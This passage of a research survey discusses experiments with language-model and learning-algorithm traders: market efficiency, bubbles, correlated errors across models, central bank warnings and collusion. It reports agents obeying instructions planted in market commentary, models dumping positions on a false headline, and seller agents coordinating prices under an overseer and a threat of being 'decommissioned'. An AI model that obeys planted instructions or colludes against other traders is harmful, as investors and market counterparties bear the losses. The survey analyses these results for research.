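These ceilings are too high if the number of trades varied a lot between runs, but the gaps are large. GPT-5.4 mini made about as many trades as needed and still lost 13% of the surplus, probably in large part because traders with less to gain displaced traders with more to gain.

One-cent bargaining may well encourage displacement. Random bidding favours buyers with high values. When everyone bids one cent above the best bid, however, a buyer with a value of $3.25 and a buyer with a value of $1.50 behave identically until the price passes $1.50. If a seller accepts before then, the unit goes to whoever bid last. Prices far from equilibrium also bring in traders who would otherwise stay out. For example, a seller with a cost of $2.25 can profit at $2.40. Struski and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can check how much of the loss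 comes from each source.

### Limits of the human comparison

The cap of 300 turns probably hurt GPT-5.4 most. Struski and colleagues accept that a longer round might have produced more trades, but argue that a slow market is inefficient until it reaches equilibrium. This is a reasonable defence of the efficiency scores but a weaker basis for judging the agents, because the prompt mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size. A trader that does not know how much time is left cannot weigh the risk of waiting. Telling the agents how many turns remained would be an easy way to test how much this matters.

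The human data are also limited. The comparison has no efficiency figures for Smith's experiment, so the claim that people trade more efficiently relies on their prices and on later experiments such as Gode and Sunder's. The comparison also sets a single group of people against an average of ten runs. The claim is probably still right, because the people's prices were less dispersed than any model's in every round.

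The smallest model's success is harder to interpret because Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of size, and the two OpenAI models may differ in other ways. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may bargain differently.

### Other auctions, other rankings

A second experiment found the opposite ranking for two OpenAI models. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) used four buyers with values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 and four sellers with costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible surplus is 120, from three trades worth 70, 45 and 5. Copies of each model traded under five sets of rules, for ten runs of five periods each. The rules included a continuous double auction and a call market, which collects sealed quotes and clears them together.

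| | Continuous double auction | Call market |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.4% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.2% | 100.0% |

GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in both markets, so smaller models aren't generally better at this task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the call market and worst in the continuous auction, although only the rules differed. In the call market, its traders only had to state a reasonable price, and the software determined the trades. In the continuous auction, they had to decide whether to accept a standing quote, post one of their own or pass. Chupilkin concludes that researchers should compare combinations of model and market, because the same model can look excellent or hopeless depending on the market.

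Each trader in this continuous auction gets one turn per period. LiCalzi and colleagues' random traders reached only about 50% under a similar restriction, so GPT-5 mini's 80% may be more impressive than the 87% GPT-5.4 mini achieved in a market with 300 turns.

Jia and Yuan (2024) had earlier run Smith's market once, for five rounds, with GPT-4 traders. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, they concluded that language models, unlike people, lack the capacity to reach equilibrium, but their results look better than that. The traders made six trades in four of the rounds and five in the other, and the average price in the last round was less than 3 cents above the equilibrium price of $2.00. Smith's volunteers finished 3 cents above it.

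Jia and Yuan base their conclusion on a "coefficient of convergence", which was 4.17 in the first round, 20.00 in the second and 2.67 in the last. It resembles Smith's α, but its values match the difference in cents between the average price and $2.00. Two trades at $1.50 and $2.50 would therefore score zero. The coefficient does not measure how widely prices scattered, and the models in the later experiment did much worse than people on that measure. Jia and Yuan also suggest that language models cannot adapt from one round to the next, but GPT-5.4 mini's falling price dispersion is evidence against this as a general claim.

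Surprisingly, GPT-4 traders made about twice as many trades as traders using the much newer GPT-5.4. The rules may explain the difference. Jia and Yuan set no cap on turns, and when traders stopped updating their prices, the software sent them up to three reminders before closing the round. A single GPT-4 run is not enough to separate the effect of the rules from that of the model.

### The missing random traders

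These three studies compare language models with people, equilibrium theory or one another. None includes ZI-C traders, and no later study appears to have run them alongside language models in Smith's market. They would be easy to add, because Struski and colleagues have released their software and a ZI-C trader needs very little code.

The auction rules should suit random traders, because anyone who has not yet traded gets many chances to draw a new price. But this is a guess until someone runs the simulation, since the 300-turn cap and the rejection of quotes that don't improve on the best one could both lower the result.

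If random traders reached 95%, they would beat even GPT-5.4 mini's best round. If they reached only 60%, the rules would account for much of GPT-5.4's poor score. For a fair comparison, the exchange should also reject quotes from the language models that would lose money, because ZI-C traders cannot make them.

In an experiment on trading radio spectrum, *BLAST* (2026) compares language-model traders with a program that follows fixed formulas. In second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the language models reached an efficiency of 64.9%, while the program reached 55.4%. Without the program as a control, the language models' score would look poor. When sellers sold directly to buyers, the program was more efficient.

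Developers of market simulators already use random traders as baselines. *TradeFM* includes a zero-intelligence agent that draws its orders from distributions measured on 450 million real trades. The agent's orders go through the same simulated exchange as the generative model's, so any difference in the results must come from what the model has learned beyond those distributions.

### Bubbles and fundamental value

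In asset markets, researchers have mostly asked whether language models keep prices close to what an asset is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used an asset that pays a dividend of either 0.40 or 1.00 in each of 30 periods, while cash earns 5% interest. The experimenter buys the asset back for 14 at the end. The average dividend, 0.70, equals the interest on 14 in cash, so the asset is worth 14 throughout.

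Twenty copies of one model traded in each market, with three markets per model. Nineteen groups of people traded under nearly the same conditions. Henning and colleagues report the mean squared difference between the price and 14, and its square root gives a typical distance:

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
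| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price across markets) | 20.7 |

Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, as people often do, but both were much smaller. GPT-3.5's prices kept rising, and Gemini's fell well below the fundamental value of 14 before recovering. Henning and colleagues call the best models' trading "textbook-rational" and advise against using language models to predict how human markets behave. That advice is sound, but it is less certain that the models traded rationally, because the buyback price equals the fundamental value. A trader that merely anchored on 14 would get the same score as one that had worked out what the asset was worth.

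When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of the six models into the same market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs, while a noticeable bubble formed in the third.

Some newer models do not trade calmly even among themselves. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market without bids or asks. Six agents forecast the next price of an asset worth 60, and the software calculates the current price by adding 3 to the average forecast and dividing by 1.05. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60, and if they all forecast 120, it is about 117. Forecasts are therefore largely self-fulfilling, so agents paid for accuracy can drive the price up by forecasting higher prices.

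Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Four of the models produced them in every run, and a fifth in 40% of its runs. With GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the price stayed at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

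More reasoning did not always bring prices closer to the asset's value. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and none with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when agents are capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not to settle on the fundamental value.

Mixing the models made the outcome unpredictable. About half of 50 runs with the same six models produced a bubble, although only two of the six formed bubbles on their own. The more advanced models adapted their behaviour to the other traders. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five Qwen3-14B agents, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and began predicting the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period, compared with their 388, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper.

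Some of the models recognised the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in the prompt. A model that recognised Smith's market could similarly quote $2.00 from memory, but the wide scatter of prices suggests that the traders in the 2026 replication did not.

Random agents are a less useful benchmark in this market than in a double auction. If six programs forecast at random between 0 and 1,000, the highest forecast allowed, the average price would be 479 and the market would almost always be in a bubble. If they forecast between 0 and 100, the price would average 50 and the market would never be in a bubble. A ZI-C trader's value or cost limits its quotes in an economically meaningful way, but nothing comparable limits a forecast. Near-random traders can also produce bubbles in laboratory asset markets, so how a bubble grows is more informative than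 whether one occurs. Saxena and colleagues test whether the price pulls away from the fundamental value faster than the 5% per period that fully rational expectations would allow. It usually did in most of the models that formed bubbles.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a test that replaced some noise traders, which buy and sell random amounts, with Claude or Gemini models. The larger the language models' share, the closer the price stayed to fundamental value. Unlike the noise traders, the language models had information showing when the price was above or below that value. The result shows that they used this information sensibly. To find out whether their reasoning added anything, researchers would need a third group of simple programs that buy below the fundamental value and sell above it.

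### When smarter programs lose surplus

Sophisticated traders lowered efficiency before language models did. In *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency in Double Auction Markets*, Chen and Tai (2003) let computer traders evolve. Each trader had 50 bargaining strategies, and after every 100 periods a selection procedure favoured and recombined the most profitable ones. Chen and Tai ran each of 20 markets twice for 10,000 periods, once with a rule against bidding above one's own value or asking below one's own cost, and once without it.

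Chen and Tai call the unrestricted traders "smart" because they can discover more strategies. These traders ended with an average efficiency of 88.8%, compared with 96.3% for the restricted ones, and did worse in 19 of the 20 markets. Their prices were also more dispersed.

Bidding above one's value can be a sensible strategy in this auction because the price is halfway between the best bid and the best ask. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 asks 0, and two buyers value the unit at 9 and 5. The second buyer can bid as much as 10 without a loss, since it would pay only 5. If the first buyer bids at random between 5 and 9 and the second between 5 and 10, the second wins 60% of the time. Chen and Tai give 20% because they count only the bids above 9. Whenever the second buyer wins, the surplus is 5 instead of 9.

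The experiment shows that traders who learn to pursue their own profit can reduce total profit. It does not show that better reasoning lowers efficiency, because "smart" here means free to use a risky kind of bid. GPT-5.4 also reduced total profit, but by waiting, whereas the evolved traders overbid. Neither had efficiency as its objective, and Struski and colleagues had explicitly told their agents to maximise their own profit.

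A low efficiency score can be more useful to a tester than a high one, because the tester may be able to use the order log to find which behaviour caused the lost efficiency. In GPT-5.4's log, the probable causes are its one-cent price steps and its failure to accept standing quotes.

The tester can then check that explanation by replacing the agents again, this time with 22 copies of a simple program that always improves the best quote by one cent and accepts a standing quote only when the gap has almost closed. If the copies also reached about 53%, those two habits would be enough to explain GPT-5.4's score. If they did much better, the tester would have to look for another cause, perhaps the opening quotes or agents that ignored their own limits.

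## Independent errors and shared errors

Random traders do little harm in a double auction partly because each one draws its prices independently. If the equilibrium price is 0.5, a ZI-C buyer with a value of 0.8 has a 62.5% chance of bidding below that on any one attempt. The chance that ten such buyers all bid below 0.5 is 0.625¹⁰, or about 1%, so a seller asking 0.5 will almost always find a buyer. If the ten buyers shared one random number, the chance that they all bid below 0.5 would be 62.5%.

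Copies of one language model are more like the buyers who share a number. They have the same training, often get similar prompts and may read the same news, so when one misjudges a stock, the others probably will too. Different models can also make the same mistakes, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. Agents can share errors in these ways without communicating or deliberately coordinating.

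### How much averaging removes

Suppose *N* agents trade the same share. Each agent's order has an error, which is the part that the share's value doesn't justify. The errors average zero over many occasions and have a variance of *s*², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is *r*. The variance of the summed errors is made up of *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* – 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

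(1 – *r*)*s*²/*N* + *rs*²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. The second does not depend on *N*, so adding agents cannot reduce the error below it. Independent random traders have an *r* of zero, so their error has no such lower limit. If *r* is 1, a thousand agents make the same error as one.

Jillian Ross and four co-authors apply this formula to language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They report a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies an *r* of about 0.48.

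| Number of agents | Variance with shared errors | Variance with independent errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.00021 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000021 | 477 |

The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance. Going from one agent to 100 therefore reduces the typical error by only about 31%, compared with 90% if the errors were independent. Two agents with independent errors would achieve about the same reduction as these 100.

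### Seven models and 64 scenarios

To get these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between the share's price and its fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, predicted its orders from the price gap alone, and treated the unexplained part as the residual. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' residuals.

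Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. Capability here means general ability, measured by either a test of knowledge and reasoning or a ranking based on users' votes. A regression on the pair's average capability, controlling for whether the same company made both models, explained 58% of the variation in these correlations when capability was measured by the test and 48% when it was measured by the ranking.

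The relationship is less certain than the reported p-values of 0.001 and below suggest. An ordinary regression treats the 21 pairs formed by the seven models as independent observations, but each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift more than a quarter of the data. A better check would be to shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often a relationship at least as strong appears by chance.

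The residuals are also not necessarily mistakes, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. They include each model's reaction to trends, volatility and analysts' views. Two competent models might both sensibly buy less when volatility is high, and their residuals would then be correlated. The residuals of a weak model that answers erratically would show little correlation with those of other models. The experiment therefore shows that capable models trade alike for reasons other than the price gap, but it is weaker evidence that they make the same errors.

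Tests with known right answers partly fill this gap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither paper studies trading.

### Accurate signals and misleading commentary

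Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets to see how similar behaviour affects prices. Each market combined one family of language models with noise traders. The fundamental value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The price rose when agents bought more than they sold and fell when they sold more.

Acting alike helped when the language models had an accurate, if noisy, estimate of fundamental value. When the price was too low, they bought together and pushed it up. In markets without noise traders, the average distance between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three by general measures, but its error was the largest because it traded least aggressively when price and value differed.

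In a second experiment, every language-model agent read eight pieces of market commentary each round. The comments were mixed and generic in one version, while in the other all eight claimed that the displayed estimate of fundamental value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the misleading comments raised the tracking error to five to seven times that of a market of noise traders. The noise traders did better because they could not read the commentary.

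With generic comments, every order the language models placed moved the price towards fundamental value. With misleading comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

This failure is less surprising given that the commentary told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. When the displayed value was 120, an agent that accepted the claim would aim for a price between about 92 and 96, so obeying the commentary was enough to produce a large tracking error. Agents that obey instructions planted in their news are dangerous. But to find out whether models misjudge news in the same way as each other, researchers would need biased reports that contain no instructions.

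The simulations also used only five random seeds per condition in the first experiment and three in the second. These are enough to detect a fivefold increase in error but too few to rank the three models with confidence.

A more serious limitation is that Ross and colleagues never varied how much the agents' information overlapped. All the agents in a market read the same comments, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shared errors from the effect of bad information. As a control, researchers could tell half of the agents that the estimate is too high and the other half that it is too low. If the formula describes this market well, most of the errors should cancel. Ross and colleagues also did not test how the number of agents affects the market, which they leave for later work. The floor therefore remains a prediction about markets, based on models answering separate scenarios.

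### Why a calm test can miss shared errors

An experimenter who tested these agents only with generic commentary would have seen every order go in the right direction. Testing more agents the same way would not have revealed the problem.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day, and a test lasts 20 days. The expected number of errors is 200, whether or not the errors are independent. If the errors are independent, about ten agents will err each day, and the tester will notice almost immediately. If the agents all err together, on one day in a hundred on average, there is an 82% chance that the test will include no such day and record no errors. To find the error, the tester has to include more kinds of days or deliberately create a bad one, which is the purpose of a stress test.

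Familiar market statistics may change little even when shared behaviour makes crashes worse. Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents follow formulas instead of consulting a language model, and Kohli took the correlation between their views from Ross and colleagues' estimate.

| | No agents | Agents hold 15% of the market |
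|---|---|---|
| Annual volatility of the share index | 19.5% | 19.7% |
| Excess kurtosis of returns (a measure of fat tails) | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Fall caused by agents in the worst 1% of five-day periods | None | At least 2.2% |

The agents had almost no effect on volatility and fat tails, but they could still make a crash worse. When Kohli replayed the share prices of the 2020 crash with agents holding 10% of the market, their selling deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the final low was slightly higher than without them. These results depend on the selling rules Kohli gave the agents, so they show how checking only volatility and fat tails could miss such a risk, but not how large the risk is on a real exchange.

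Allocative efficiency may not reveal an error that all traders share. Suppose a false report makes everyone in Smith's 22-trader market overestimate what a unit is worth to them by $0.50. Buyers will pay $0.50 more and sellers will demand $0.50 more, so the equilibrium price rises from $2.00 to $2.50. The same people trade, and efficiency is still 100%. But the five buyers with the highest values gain only $1.25 in total instead of $3.75, and the one with a true value of $2.25 loses money.

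If each trader instead misjudged their value by $0.50 in a random direction, some of the wrong people would probably trade, which would lower efficiency. An efficiency score can therefore reveal independent errors but miss an error that everybody shares. A shared error can show up in average prices, where independent errors tend to cancel out.

### What central banks have said

Central banks began to warn about correlated AI trading before there was much evidence of it. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". She added that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

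The Bank of England's public statements have become more urgent. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes the risks from AI as likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asks for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, which lets investors trade without moving the price much (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

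Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify volatility (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). In November 2026, he expressed concern about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across major economies, also plans to pay particular attention to areas where market behaviour may become correlated, according to A-Team Insight.

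Research has not yet shown whether the agents now trading on real markets behave this way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live agent trading. The experiments it cites had mixed results. In Federal Reserve experiments, language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them.

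The Federal Reserve result is reassuring about herding in the strict sense, in which traders set aside their own information to copy others. It is less reassuring about shared errors, because agents that ignore one another can still make the same mistake at the same time if they reason alike about the same news.

Central banks are now running their own simulations. The European Central Bank compared language models with programs that learn by trial and error. The learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to extreme dynamics resembling bank runs. The language models were less prone to such runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. In *Project Logos*, the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building a simulated market with language models as portfolio managers, partly to study whether reliance on the same models makes decisions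 more alike.

### Whether mixing models helps

If sharing a model is the problem, using different models is an obvious remedy. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, with agents that bet on quiz questions with one right and one wrong answer. Among agents that used the same small Llama model, errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with five to 40 agents got 66% to 70% of the questions right, no better than a single agent's 70%.

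Using different models made errors somewhat less correlated. In a comparison of four model families, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, but any gain in accuracy was within the margin of error. The quiz focuses on common misconceptions, which may make the models' errors more alike than they would be in trading.

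Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78% and the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. A developer who evaluated one agent at a time would see the gain in accuracy but not the rise in correlation.

Ross and colleagues are more pessimistic about mixing models, because sharing a developer did not significantly predict correlation in their data. This evidence is weak, since they list two models from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs with a common developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used a much larger sample and found that models from the same developer made more similar errors.

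Their theoretical argument is stronger. They divide the residual into a part shared by agents from the same model family, a part shared by all agents because they face the same conditions, and a part specific to each agent. Mixing model families reduces only the first part. In their simulation, the main shared condition was that all agents began with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Testers could remove this source of correlation by varying the starting portfolios, but they can't vary real news.

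Shared news is harder to deal with because it can lead different models to make the same error. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a false headline to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three sold their entire position. A market that mixed these models would have no agent left to buy. In the simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, whose orders all arrived within one decision cycle. An automatic freeze on orders, which the language model could not control, prevented the crash.

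Kohli separates the two kinds of error. When one provider's model misread the news, the agents' selling lowered the index by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When every model received the same misleading signal, the index fell 1.22% with today's dominant provider and 1.28% with ten equal ones. Spreading the agents evenly across providers reduced the damage from one model's error but not from an error that all the models made.

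Large market-wide falls in Kohli's simulation came mainly from automated selling rules that many agents triggered at the same time. Diversifying the providers hardly changed these losses. Varying the rules' settings, spreading sales over several days and limiting how much the agents could trade together reduced them by 63%.

Mixing models can also create new instability. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, mixed markets sometimes produced bubbles even though only a minority of the agents tended to form them. The number of providers is therefore a poor guide to how a group of agents will behave. A tester can measure how correlated the agents' errors are by giving each agent the same scenarios and comparing the errors, as long as the scenarios include false news as well as ordinary trading days.

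## Collusion and manipulation

Agents can act together because it is profitable, at other traders' expense. This differs from acting alike by accident because they share an error, which usually loses them money.

Traders collude when they compete less than they could and earn more as a result. Sellers might all keep their asks high, for example, even though each could win more business by undercutting the others. Antitrust enforcers usually look for communication or shared intent, while many economists look only at behaviour. Traders manipulate a market when they trade to move a price so that they can profit from how others react. In the classic scheme, speculators drive up a price, wait for other traders to follow and then sell to them.

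A zero-intelligence trader can't collude or manipulate the market. If a rival undercuts it, it draws its next ask from the same range as before, so it can't punish the rival or reward one that keeps its price high. Its purchases may happen to push up a price, but it does not wait for others to follow before it sells.

Random traders can produce prices that look collusive. In the earlier market with 10 buyers and 15 sellers, the equilibrium price was 50, but ZI-C traders traded at an average of about 75. Treating every price above equilibrium as a sign of collusion would have given a false positive here, because the sellers chose their asks at random.

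### Why holding back can pay

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) is the most detailed study of collusion between AI traders. It simulates a market in which a few speculators know what an asset is worth. When one speculator buys, the price rises for all of them, so each has a reason to want the others to place smaller orders.

Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

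| Units bought | Price rise | First speculator earns | Second speculator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $8.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 3 and 3 | $6.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

In the competitive outcome, both speculators buy 4 units, and neither can earn more by changing only its own order. In a cartel, both would buy 3, but each could then earn more by buying 4.5, at the other's expense.

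Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if traders earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by changing strategy alone. Their definition doesn't require agreement or intent, so even random traders can meet it. Two programs that chose their orders at random between 2 and 4 units would earn about $17.67 each on average, because their average order would be 3 units.

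### Two speculators that learn

In the full simulation, the asset lasts for one period, like an option that is about to expire, and its value is different each time. Besides the two speculators, there are three kinds of participant:

- Noise traders place orders of random size.
- Information-insensitive investors sell when the price is above its long-run average and buy when it is below, whatever the news.
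- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets the price.

When the asset is worth more than usual, the speculators buy and the price rises. Information-insensitive investors then sell at a price still below the asset's value.

Each speculator is a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error. It keeps a table that estimates how much each possible order will earn, now and later, in each situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each period, the program updates one of them:

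new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first the programs mostly choose orders at random, then increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They can't communicate or see each other's orders. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Each run took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

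### Collusion through punishment

When there was little noise trading, the speculators earned about three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. Their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. In the simplified example, each would buy 3.5 units and earn $17.50.

With so little noise, the size of a price move shows how much the speculators traded. The programs learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large orders after a big one. A speculator that deviates by placing a large order therefore faces large orders from its rival in the next period.

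The programs arrived at this strategy without reasoning about each other. Early in training, large orders earned the most because the rival was still choosing at random. Once both programs placed large orders, profits fell, and the programs lowered their estimates of what those orders would earn. Through occasional experiments, they then found that small orders did better after a moderate price move. Small orders also kept later price moves moderate, so the programs tended to keep placing them. After a big price move, large orders remained the best choice, which works as a punishment.

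Dou and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. In one test, they forced a trained speculator to place a larger order for a single period. That speculator gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

They also added unexpected orders from noise traders. An addition equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order caused no reaction on average. Additions of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all caused reactions of about the same size, which suggests that the programs respond when the price crosses a threshold.

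Finally, they removed the previous price from the programs' information, and the extra profit fell to zero. This is the strongest evidence of the three because it shows the speculators needed past prices to sustain the collusion.

### Collusion through biased learning

When noise trading is heavy, speculators cannot punish a rival who stops colluding, because a big price move no longer shows that a rival has stopped colluding. The speculators still earned more than competing traders would have, but for a reason other than the threat of punishment.

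Suppose a program tries a large buy order just as noise traders are also buying. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and its estimate of the profit from large orders drops so far that it rarely tries one again. If noise traders are selling instead, the program makes a large profit and its estimate rises too high. It then keeps placing large orders, and the later results correct the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Luck affects profits more on large orders than on small ones, so the programs end up avoiding large orders.

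When Dou and colleagues forced one of these speculators to place a larger order, it again gained at its rival's expense, but this time the rival did not react. The researchers call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through biased learning "artificial stupidity".

| | Little noise trading | Heavy noise trading |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit of each speculator | 54 | 54 |
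| Result for information-insensitive investors | –108 | –88 |
| Result for noise traders | About 0 | –20 |
| Rival's reaction to a larger order | Trades aggressively in the next period | None |

The speculators' profits are the same in both markets, so one can't tell from profits whether the programs use a sophisticated strategy or have learned badly. Most of the other traders' losses would have occurred without collusion. If profits were about 10% higher than under competition, competing speculators would have earned about 49 each, and collusion would account for about 10 of the 108 that investors lost in the market with little noise.

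The two causes need different remedies. Hiding past prices from the programs stops them from punishing each other, but it should make little difference to biased learners, which hardly use those prices. Biased learners also miss an easy profit. In the simplified example, one that bought 4.5 units while its rival bought 3 would earn $20.25, and the rival would not retaliate. A developer who noticed this would have good reason to fix the program, and the fix would make the market more competitive.

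Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because he argues that it means a secret agreement, which the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out. His objection is most persuasive for biased learning, in which neither trader responds to the other. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier definition of collusion in the field might exclude this case. The objection is less persuasive for punishment, since each speculator holds back because of how its rival would respond. Whatever the behavior is called, regulators who look for communication or intent may find neither, as Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*.

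Goldstein also considers experiments on algorithms more realistic than experiments on people, because an algorithm's behavior isn't affected by the knowledge that it is in a laboratory. But the simulated market may still be unrealistic. These speculators learned together for at least 20 million periods under fixed rules, whereas a hedge fund that trains a program in its own simulator may later run it against programs that weren't part of the training. Researchers could check how much this matters by pairing speculators from different runs and seeing whether they still hold back.

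### Language models as sellers

Language models have read about cartels, so they don't need millions of periods to learn how cartels work. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Kushal Agrawal and five co-authors tested whether such models would collude. Five models acted as buyers and five as sellers. Each lot of metal was worth $100 to a buyer and cost a seller $80, and each model could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the two.

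In the standard version, sellers could send one another a message every round. The experimenters also tried removing the messages, adding an overseer that read them, and adding a message from the sellers' chief executive. When there was an overseer, sellers were warned that they would lose their licences if they colluded. The chief executive told sellers that a scoring system tracked their average price and that they would be "decommissioned" if they did not maintain healthy margins. All the sellers in these versions used GPT-4.1.

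| | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is a rough estimate, which divides the sellers' total profit by their average profit per trade.

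Agrawal and colleagues conclude that messages increase collusion. Sellers who could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asks grew more alike over time. Another language model also rated their reasoning as more coordinated. But they seem to have made about half as many trades as sellers without messages, and they earned less in total, so if they formed a cartel, it was unsuccessful. The confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap, so these differences are uncertain.

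Pressure from the chief executive had a much clearer effect on prices, and the overseer did little to counter it. This doesn't show that the sellers coordinated, because the message gave each seller a reason to refuse to sell at low prices whatever its rivals did. Sending the same message to sellers who cannot communicate would help distinguish coordination from individual responses to the message.

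In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 sellers got an average of $91.44, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which compromised more readily with buyers, got $88.63. A mixed group got $89.37.

Every price between $80 and $100 is an equilibrium in Agrawal and colleagues' market, because five buyers each want one lot and five sellers each offer one. They treat $90 as the competitive price and anything higher as a possible sign of collusion. The midpoint is no more competitive than other prices in the range, although random bids and asks that cross would also produce an average price of $90. At $96, sellers get most of the gains, perhaps because they bargained harder than buyers, which can happen without collusion.

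Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied language models that set prices for competing firms, a simpler task than bargaining with buyers. The models soon charged more than competing firms would in theory, partly out of concern about starting a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. A developer who tests a pricing agent with one set of instructions therefore can't assume it will behave the same way with another.

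### Testing for collusion
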